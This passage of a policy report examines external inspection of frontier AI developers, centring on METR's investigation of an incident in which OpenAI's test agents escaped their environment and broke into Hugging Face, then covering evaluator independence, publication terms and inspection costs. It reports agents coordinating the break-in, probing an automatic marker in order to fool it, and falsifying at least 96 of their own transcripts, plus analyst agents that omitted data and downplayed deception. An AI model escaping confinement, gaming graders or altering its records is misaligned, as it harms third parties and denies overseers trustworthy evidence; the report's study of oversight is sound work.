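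Some of METR's criticism that year required only documents. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. In May, it reviewed another Anthropic document, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from this model automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR had some non-public material for this review, much as the AI Office has when it receives a Model Report. Reviewers can detect a weak argument from a document alone if they have the full text.

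### The terms of the investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. METR published the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August.

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

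The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes, though a regulator enforcing Article 55 of the AI Act would probably have started with those topics.

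OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The investigators could not question the internal research model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems, so it had to ask for datasets and wait for staff to produce them.

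METR was free to describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty in the public version, down from more than a hundred in the private version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

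### How the evidence changed between visits

On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts OpenAI had selected and part of the record of messages the agents had sent each other. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million message entries. Most of these entries were fragments of files, and the set contained somewhat more than 70,000 separate messages and files. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the datasets were or how OpenAI had put them together.

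On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data but said they could proceed without it if they described the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose to proceed without it, saying the full set would take substantial extra time to assemble, and invited the team back on 5 and 6 August to go through the existing data again. There the investigators learned that OpenAI had found the transcripts, which by then numbered about 285, by searching for signs of known steps in the break-in. This method misses agents that contributed in ways nobody had thought to search for.

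To find out how much was missing, the team drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team found transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. Because fifteen messages are too few for a firm estimate, OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and found transcripts for a quarter of those. Allowing for some messages it had failed to match, OpenAI estimated that the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the agent activity.

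The investigators had therefore spent two visits studying less than a third of the relevant activity. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead them, and its own staff produced the figure that showed how incomplete the data were. But if the team had published after the first visit, as it had originally planned, it could not have said how much it was missing.

OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, on 15 and 16 August. It had chosen them with a simple search for every run in the test between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the agents' main message board, similar to a search the investigators had proposed. Anyone with access to the same database can repeat the search, and it does not depend on anyone's judgment of which transcripts are important. This set and the earlier one, which partly overlapped, contained about 1,300 transcripts in total.

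### The completeness test

The team repeated its test on the larger set. It drew 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July and told an AI agent to search the transcripts exhaustively for the moment each message was written. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, METR believes it found the right author, or the author of an automatic script that sent the message, but not the action itself. It found no author for the remaining message. METR's detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so one of the smaller figures must be wrong, but the error hardly affects the result.

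METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is slightly optimistic, since finding 99 of 100 authors is compatible with a true share of about 95%. METR estimates that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of the activity, because many had gaps or stopped early.

This test applies the method of comparing a developer's run list with an independent record of the same events. The messages came from one system and the transcripts from another, so if OpenAI had left out many transcripts, many messages would have had no matching transcript. However, OpenAI supplied both datasets, and the test could not detect an agent that read the board but never wrote on it. The agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the messages sent through the same internal service,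 and METR found this plausible but did not check it carefully.

### Altered records and unreliable analysts

A complete record can still be false. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, the agents had altered what the transcript showed so that it did not match what had happened. The investigators discovered this only on their third visit. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments. They saw no sign of a more ambitious alteration, but a successful one might leave no trace. Their search also missed at least one real case, so the true number is probably higher.

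Checksums don't help here, because the file was already false when the inspectors first saw it. If the model under test can interfere with the system that records its actions, inspectors also need a record made somewhere the model can't reach, such as the logs of the machines it contacted.

The investigators could not read everything, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the analysis to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one write-up played down an act that METR considered plainly malicious and deceptive.

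The analysis also involved a conflict of interest, because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them. It ran twelve automated searches of the whole dataset and had little time to read the results of three of them. METR is less certain of its account of this incident than of its accounts of simpler ones, but says it could not have done the work in six days without AI. A regulator could at least avoid the conflict by using a model from a different developer.

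### The two accounts compared

OpenAI published its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on the same day. The two accounts are only partly independent because OpenAI used METR's findings in its analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance, and checking the report's claims was outside the agreed scope.

| Point | OpenAI's account | METR's account | Where the difference comes from |
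|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April to late July | Mostly 7 to 13 July | The dates OpenAI set for the investigation |
| Early warnings | Alerts on 27 June and 5 July | Not covered | OpenAI's own incident records |
| Models involved | An internal research model did most of it; GPT-5.6 Sol also took part | The same two, at about 95 and 5 per cent | METR's count of transcripts |
| Number of agents | No comparable totals in the main narrative | About 1,200 used the board; about 700 joined the attack | Messages and transcripts |
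| Motive | To find solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the automatic marker worked, in order to fool it | Different readings of the agents' reasoning |
| Tampering with records | No observed attempt affected the logs that markers and monitors see | At least 96 transcripts contain false entries | Unresolved |
| Deceiving people | Little evidence | Little evidence, but METR cannot rule it out | No real difference |
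| Causes in training | Cheating increased during the relevant training | Not covered | OpenAI's training records |
| Whether current monitoring would have caught it | Yes, more than a day before the break-in | Not covered | OpenAI's own analysis, which METR did not check |

OpenAI had already announced the incident on 21 July and described the agents' message board at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compares the two later reports. She credits METR and Redwood with the number of agents and with the finding that the agents were not after the answers to the test. She also notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents. METR did not print them either, but it wrote that each agent was told to use only one specified method and warned that any other would count as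 a failure.

The disagreement about motive affects what should be done next. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could reduce the temptation by keeping solutions out of their reach. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and wanted to make their cheating look legitimate, which hiding the solutions would not have stopped. METR's explanation is better supported because it traced individual messages to the agents that wrote them and read the reasoning around them. OpenAI had all of this material and more, so it could have published a similar analysis.

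The two statements about tampering may both be accurate. METR found that in this test OpenAI's marker did not read the transcripts, so false entries could not have influenced the scores. But if the monitors read the same transcripts that METR received, some of what they read was false, and OpenAI's statement is wrong or at least badly worded. A regulator could settle this by asking which record the monitors use and comparing it with one altered transcript.

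The early warnings are the most important part of OpenAI's report that METR could not examine. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff linked the activity to the cyber test. They also noticed that the agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After a second alert, on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity again on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced it the day after. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". No outsider has published an examination of the messages in which staff made the 27 June decision.

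### What came from the visits and what came from the data

Most of what METR added came from the data. It learned the number of agents, the motive and the false entries from messages and transcripts, which OpenAI could in principle have provided through a secure remote connection. Working on site helped little while the data were incomplete. After two days at OpenAI, the investigators had reached no confident conclusions, and their report improved greatly once they had 1,196 transcripts selected by a clear rule.

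A regulator's written demand can use the same kind of rule, by asking for every transcript that matches a stated search between stated dates.

The visits let the team learn from researchers how OpenAI had built the datasets, which exposed the gap. An OpenAI researcher also helped the team examine about 18.8 million message-system entries outside its own dataset and confirm that they did not look like deliberate messages. OpenAI supplied 20 exact times so the team could check its reconstruction of when individual actions occurred. The team could have learned all of this through a long exchange of letters, but probably not within three weeks.

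OpenAI might also have refused to send more than a thousand transcripts with unredacted reasoning out of its offices, given how few quotations it allowed to be published. If so, the visits were mainly a condition for getting the data, and a regulator with secure remote access might not need them as often. The arrangement was also weaker than an inspection, because OpenAI staff ran the search that selected the final transcripts and the investigators could not themselves search the company's systems.

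Neither the visits nor the data could make up for the narrow scope. An inspector with legal powers could have asked for the alert of 27 June, interviewed the people on call and compared their accounts with the messages they sent that day. The interviews would have been most valuable, because agent transcripts cannot show why staff let a test continue.

### What the EU knew

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, write that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office, so the EU did not learn of it only from a company blog post. They argue that the act required this incident to be reported but may not cover future ones. The AI Office still depended on OpenAI to come forward, and Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible when it announced the break-in on 16 July.

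An agreed investigation can leave out relevant incidents. In September, The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that thousands of OpenAI's agents had allegedly taken control of a German website in May. This is probably the Austrian wiki incident that OpenAI reported to the Commission, and it took place before the period METR was allowed to investigate.

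The other case concerned "RubyGems", a newly discovered security incident. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had not filed a formal report. The act does not state precisely how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. If a developer decides that an incident is not serious enough to report, the AI Office may have no document to review and no obvious reason to visit.

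## Who inspects, for how long, and who controls the findings

OpenAI could set the dates and topics of METR's investigation because METR was there by invitation. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outsiders much wider access, but that access still depends on the companies' agreement. Any agreement or future law has to specify who inspects, how long the inspectors stay, and who decides what can be published.

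### Government inspectors, paid auditors and independent evaluators

A government inspector's findings can lead to binding orders, while a private evaluator can only recommend changes. Government inspectors are hard to hire because people who can tell good elicitation from bad can earn far more at the companies they would inspect.

*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* suggests avoiding government pay limits by creating a self-regulatory organisation, funded by the industry and supervised by a public agency. Each member company would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency, and developers could lend staff to help write the audit rules. One objection is that companies would capture such a body. The paper argues that they already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that a formal process would at least be public.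 This argument is stronger in finance, where the American self-regulator for brokers oversees more than 3,000 firms, than in AI, where there are perhaps ten frontier developers and each would help govern the body that inspects it.

An auditor paid by the developer can start quickly and bring a large staff, but wanting to keep its client can distort its readings, as happened with factory auditors in Gujarat. Anthropic's first embedded partner has commercial ties of this kind. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test its models and safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

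Accenture also sells services built on Claude. Anthropic had earlier announced a joint business group with the firm, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest enterprise customers. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but a damning report on Claude would hurt Accenture's sales of those services.

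Independent evaluators such as METR have the expertise and don't compete with developers for customers. But they are few, and many of them know the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges contends that METR would probably have to recuse itself over conflicts of interest under the independence rules for financial auditors, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

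The second point is hard to answer. The first proves less than Gyges thinks, because METR had already reported publicly that one of Anthropic's risk documents did not adequately support its conclusion. Friendship can still affect what evaluators choose to look at, and readers of their reports can't see that effect.

### The terms evaluators want

On 18 September 2026 more than a hundred researchers and heads of evaluation organisations, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, published an open letter. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for at least the following:

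- The evaluators keep full editorial control. The developer doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and doesn't make payment depend on the findings.
- Each developer takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators may publish their methods, evidence and terms of access after a time-limited redaction process, and may speak to the company's board without a filter.
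- The company doesn't retaliate for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing, and the evaluators' funding does not depend on pleasing it.
- Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, except to customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic appears to break the first condition.

The September paper by Charnock and colleagues, from the research organisation GovAI, covers seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish, and whom they alert to a serious problem. It recommends starting with how the developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what security controls restrict those agents, and whether its models are aligned. It also recommends that evaluators see whatever employees doing similar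 risk assessments see, and that the developer give a reason for each refusal.

The paper proposes that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A named senior employee would answer for the company's response, serious unresolved concerns would go to the board, and the company would publish what it intended to fix. Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators report to a government body only after other channels had failed. For a regulator this is the weakest part of the plan, because an evaluator who found an unreported incident would tell the company's directors, and the AI Office might not be told. The three starting subjects also leave out dangerous capability evaluations, so a regulator that wanted embedded evaluators to check a system card's biology claims would have to add them.

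### From the September pledges to the November agreements

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

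Critics distrusted Amodei's call to slow the AI race because of its source. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave six METR staff equipment and workspace in its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that SecureBio is also working with the company and that Hugging Face is in early talks. Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. This standard is looser than the AI Evaluator Forum's rule against other significant business, and Accenture could plausibly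 meet it.

OpenAI announced four partners on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them published their own accounts of the terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | Employee-like, for six staff | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
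| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing or internal use | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Staff conversations are publishable only with OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its interpretability researchers work with model internals | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
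| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success | Model snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities | The first phase covers one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; a handful of models, their written reasoning and many transcripts | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

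Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

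In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work but still fell short of Altman's promise. He describes Goodfire's role as much like contract work, which is consistent with the project's findings going first to OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list.

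The rules on conversations matter most for finding unreported work. Suppose an engineer on the hypothetical biology team tells an evaluator that the team ran a fourth set-up, which scored 60 per cent. Under Apollo's terms, the evaluator could publish this only if it found the run in the logs or the company confirmed it. If the company declined, the evaluator could warn readers by reporting the refusal and explaining how it limited the conclusions. But the evaluator may never hear of the run unless the engineer mentions it, and the approved list discourages engineers from doing so.

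### Who decides what the public reads

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised editorial freedom in September. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations, who said that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or carry them to rivals. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said the argument is hard to settle because the information a company regards as crucial intellectual property is often what an outsider needs to judge the risk.

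Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported in October that METR's agreement lets it publish its conclusions without a company veto. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

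Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up its research would also help competitors. But readers have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence, much as they do with an audit opinion. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second expert's reading would be most useful in such cases.

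Other regulators publish some findings and keep others secret. American bank supervisors keep their ratings secret, partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank. The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports on nuclear plants but withholds security details. The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm corrects them within twelve months. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix the problems, but investors don't learn about them during that year.

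OpenAI wants a similar interval. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's seven principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. The request is reasonable for a security hole in a test environment, which an attacker could use. It is much less reasonable for a finding that the company exaggerated how thoroughly it had elicited a model's capabilities, because the delay protects only the company's reputation. An agreement should distinguish between these two kinds of finding and set a maximum number of days for any delay.

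The better way to protect intellectual property is to send the full text to someone with a duty of secrecy. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This matters because the internal models that Transluce can't write about publicly include the kind that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. But the committee belongs to the organisation under review. A regulator bound by professional secrecy could read the same text and check whether the redactions hid anything besides trade secrets.

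### How long inspectors should stay

Charnock and colleagues distinguish visits at the developer's discretion, periodic visits, visits after an event, and unannounced visits at the evaluator's discretion. Periodic visits are the easiest to plan, but a company can prepare for them, and the findings soon become outdated. Transluce's six weeks are shorter than the 69 days between Anthropic's last two major releases, so a pilot of that length could end before inspectors had observed the full testing of any new model.

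Event-triggered visits send inspectors where something has already gone wrong, and they work best if the terms are set beforehand. At OpenAI, eight days passed between the public announcement of the Hugging Face attack and the agreement to let outsiders in, and the investigators then lost time finding out which records were missing. An evaluator who already knew the systems could have started with the right search. The weak point of these visits is the trigger, because in most cases the developer decides whether there has been an incident to report.

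Continuous presence avoids that problem and removes most of the advantage a developer gains by preparing for a visit. Charnock and colleagues recommend it because evaluators can follow changes as they happen and test whether a promised correction works. They would accept repeated visits of flexible length, with follow-up after incidents, only as an interim measure. Continuous evaluators would also be present while the team in the biology example was choosing its 55 per cent mark, a decision that is difficult to reconstruct afterwards. However, they see far more secrets than visitors do and have more time to come to see the developer's staff as colleagues. Unannounced visits add most where a regulator relies on filings and occasional visits, and least where evaluators are already on site.

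### Supervisors with discretion

Wills argues that public officials should have this continuous role. These supervisors could use their standing access to a company without opening a formal investigation. At their own discretion, they might pass one developer's good practice on to another, ask for a change, delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Wills argues that this approach suits a field in which the most serious risks are still speculative and detailed rules would soon be out of date. Companies would have a reason to be candid, because candour could earn them lighter treatment, and supervisors would know about internal models before the public did.

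*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* adds two tests to his condition that nothing else would work. The objective must be important enough to outweigh the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision must be able to achieve it. The case is strong on the first test, but critics can fairly attack the second. Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks, so it's hard to tell whether they are doing their job until a bank fails, and then almost any failure looks partly like their fault. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not acted forcefully enough.

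Conti-Brown and Vanatta, in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, describe supervision as a system in which public and private parties manage the same risks. Sharing that work blurs responsibility. If an official sat in the meeting where a developer decided that a model was below its threshold, and raised no objection, the developer could later cite the official's silence in its defence.

Wills concedes that supervision could produce arbitrary decisions, uncertainty for companies, and excessive zeal, and that a supervisor's files would attract hackers. He would presumably reply to the complaint about standards that AI has none yet, and that people with standing access are the most likely to work out what they should be. A sensible compromise is to let supervisors decide what to examine and request, but require a written, dated reason whenever they find a serious problem and decide not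 to act. The NRC staff at Davis-Besse and the Fed's supervisors in California would then have had to record their reasons for waiting so that someone else could review them.

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors leaves out the legal power that makes Wills's model work. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation. A law would meet Gyges's objection about revocable access only if it also stopped the developer from choosing its evaluator.

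### Losing access, changing sides and leaking secrets

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to inspect may soften its report to keep that access. Financial auditing has a partial remedy. When a listed American company dismisses its auditor, it must announce this within four business days and describe any recent disagreements, and the auditor must state publicly whether that account is accurate. Companies don't have to say why they dismissed the auditor, so investors often learn little. Even so, AI developers could adopt the same rule now, and an evaluator's departure would at least become public. Gujarat's reform went further by assigning auditors by lottery and paying them from a central fund. There are so few qualified AI evaluators that a lottery would have only a handful to choose from, but a central fund would work with any number.

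An inspector who hopes for a job at the inspected company may be lenient well before leaving. American law bars a bank's senior federal examiners from working for that bank for a year after they leave government, and OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessments also provides for cooling-off periods. These rules don't cover everyone. KPMG obtained the PCAOB's confidential inspection lists partly from an inspector it had hired and partly from a current PCAOB employee who hoped to join the firm. In AI, a long ban would also deter good recruits, since the frontier developers are the main employers in the field.

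Some inspectors come to see things as the company does without ever changing jobs. The NRC limits how long a resident inspector stays at one plant to prevent this, and American bank regulators rotate the examiners who lead their teams at large banks. Rotation did not prevent a supervisory failure at Wells Fargo, where staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had a resident team there, and its own 2017 review found that examiners had known of 700 whistleblower complaints in 2010 and failed to follow them up properly. The AI Evaluator Forum's call for several organisations in each company is probably the better safeguard, because a second team has no stake in the first one's judgement. But it helps only if the teams examine the same question, and OpenAI's four partners mostly examine different ones.

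According to Reuters, the measures under discussion in October to prevent leaks included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Having employees watch would reduce the risk of theft but ruin most interviews. The bar on working at two developers is sensible for individuals, but if it covered whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody could compare the two from the inside. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and separating them from work unrelated to the assessment.

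Secrecy laws can't guarantee that inspection findings stay confidential either. In 2014 a former New York Fed examiner working at Goldman Sachs obtained confidential supervisory documents from an old colleague, and the bank later paid more than $86 million in penalties to the state and the Federal Reserve. In that case, as at KPMG, the information leaked to an inspected company. AI developers worry about leaks to their rivals, and regulators should worry about both kinds.

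### Whether access produces evidence

Even when a company gives inspectors access, the public may learn little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title and asks how to make the results of the new access useful. The investigation at OpenAI supports the objection, since METR's visits established little until the team had fuller data. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

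Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) replies that access isn't itself evidence, but some questions can't be answered without it. Outsiders have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and habits as much as on the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

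The two positions are compatible, and together they suggest how to write an agreement. The agreement should list the claims that the evaluators will check, such as "we ran every biology test on the final snapshot", and name the records that would confirm or refute each one. It should require the evaluators to report which of those records they received, who selected them, and what they could not establish. Transluce has promised part of this, since it will publish each request for access and OpenAI's answer. If an agreement gives evaluators desks, laptops and employee-like access but names no claims, they could spend months on site and still have nothing definite to report about a system card.

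## What inspections cost and which developers to visit

If a regulator names the claims it wants to check, it can estimate what a visit will cost and decide whether checking them is worth the money. It also has to choose which developers to visit, because a developer may be in breach even if a desk review finds nothing wrong.

### What other regulators spend

The best figures come from American nuclear power. Baseline inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took 2,018 hours a year at a site with two reactors before recent cuts, according to its *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Those hours cost about $680,000 at the $337 hourly rate in the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Each reactor also pays an annual fee of $5,554,000 towards research, rule-making and other work that the NRC can't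 bill to a particular plant. The inspection hours cost about 6 per cent as much as the two reactors' combined annual fees.

On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commission voted for changes that cut those hours by 38 per cent, to about 1,245, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. That figure includes changes to security inspections that were still only proposals. The commission also changed an engineering inspection from every year to every three years, which the NRC expects to free another 117 hours a year for other work.

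The PCAOB, which inspects company auditors, spends a similar amount on each case. Its 2026 budget is $362.1 million, a cut of $37.6 million, according to Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*). The 2025 budget was therefore about $400 million. CAalley reports that the PCAOB reviewed more than 880 audits that year, so each review cost at most about $450,000. The true figure is lower because the budget also pays for writing standards and enforcement. The PCAOB says it has more than 500 inspectors, so each audit takes up to seven months of one inspector's time.

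Drug inspections are much cheaper. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office reported that inspecting all 3,249 foreign drug plants every two years would cost the FDA $67 million to $71 million a year. That is $41,000 to $44,000 a visit, or about $65,000 in today's dollars. Portugal's bank inspections cost far more, about €1.25 million for each banking group.

The cost of an AI inspection would probably fall between these. Six people working for eight weeks, including preparation and the report, would take 1,920 hours. At the NRC's hourly rate that is about $650,000, so €600,000 is a reasonable assumption once travel and secure equipment are included. About $154 of that rate covers the pay and benefits of the staff who do the work, and the rest is overhead. If AI specialists' pay and benefits were three times as high and overhead stayed the same, the inspection would cost about €1.1 million.

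### What a visit costs the developer

If ten of the developer's staff each spend two weeks finding records, answering questions and rerunning tests, their time costs €400,000 at an assumed €4,000 per person per working day. That is a small cost for a large company. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. For a developer with 5,000 staff, that would equal 67 full-time jobs, whereas the visit would take less than half a year of one person's time. But the work falls on a few people, who may also be the ones preparing the next model's safety tests.

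Delaying a release can cost far more. If a new model would add 2 per cent to the revenue of a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, holding it back for a week would cost about €7.7 million, or nearly 13 times the regulator's bill. Some of that revenue would be delayed rather than lost. A regulator that inspects finished work after release, as the PCAOB does, avoids almost all of this cost, but the public may already be using a model that the developer tested badly.

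The developer also risks losing secrets. If a visit had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a training method worth €500 million, the average loss would be €500,000 per visit. Nobody knows the real probability, but a risk of that size would justify paying for locked rooms and company laptops.

### A worked example

All the inputs here are assumptions. One developer in five is in breach of its duties. A desk review detects 30 per cent of breaches and a visit detects 80 per cent. Neither method wrongly finds a compliant developer in breach, and inspectors are as likely to find a breach that the desk review missed as any other. A visit costs the regulator €600,000. In Norway's experiment with importers, visits found far more violations than postal forms did, but the experiment did not measure these detection rates, so the 30 and 80 per cent figures are guesses.

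The steps are easiest to follow with an imaginary 1,000 developers:

1. Of the 1,000, 200 are in breach. The desk review catches 60 of them and clears the other 940 developers.
2. Among those 940, 140 are still in breach, or about 15 per cent.
3. The regulator visits all 940 and finds 112 of the 140 breaches.
4. That leaves 828 developers with a clean visit, of which 28 are in breach, or about 3 per cent.

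The 940 visits cost €564 million and uncover 112 breaches, or about €5 million for each breach found. A visit after a clean desk review therefore pays if finding a breach is worth more than about €5 million. In general:

break-even value = cost of visit / (chance of breach × share of breaches a visit detects)

With these numbers, that is €600,000 / (0.149 × 0.8).

The value of finding a breach depends on the harm that correcting it prevents. Fines don't add to this value, because they only move money from the developer to the state. Suppose a faulty biology test raises the chance of a €10 billion disaster by one in a thousand, and inspectors find the fault early enough to remove the extra risk. Finding it is then worth €10 million, which is more than the visit costs. If only one breach in ten is that serious and the rest are late paperwork, finding an average breach is worth little more than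 €1 million, which doesn't cover the cost of the visit by itself. A regulator should therefore use its visits to check claims that would be dangerous if false. Visits may also improve other developers' behaviour, which the example leaves out.

### Which assumption matters most

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others as they were.

| Change | Chance of breach after a clean desk review | Chance after a clean visit as well | Break-even value of finding a breach |
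|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 3% | €5.0 million |
| 5% of developers in breach | 4% | 0.7% | €21 million |
| 35% in breach | 27% | 7% | €2.7 million |
| Desk review detects 10% | 18% | 4% | €4.1 million |
| Desk review detects 60% | 9% | 2% | €8.3 million |
| Visit detects 40% | 15% | 10% | €10 million |
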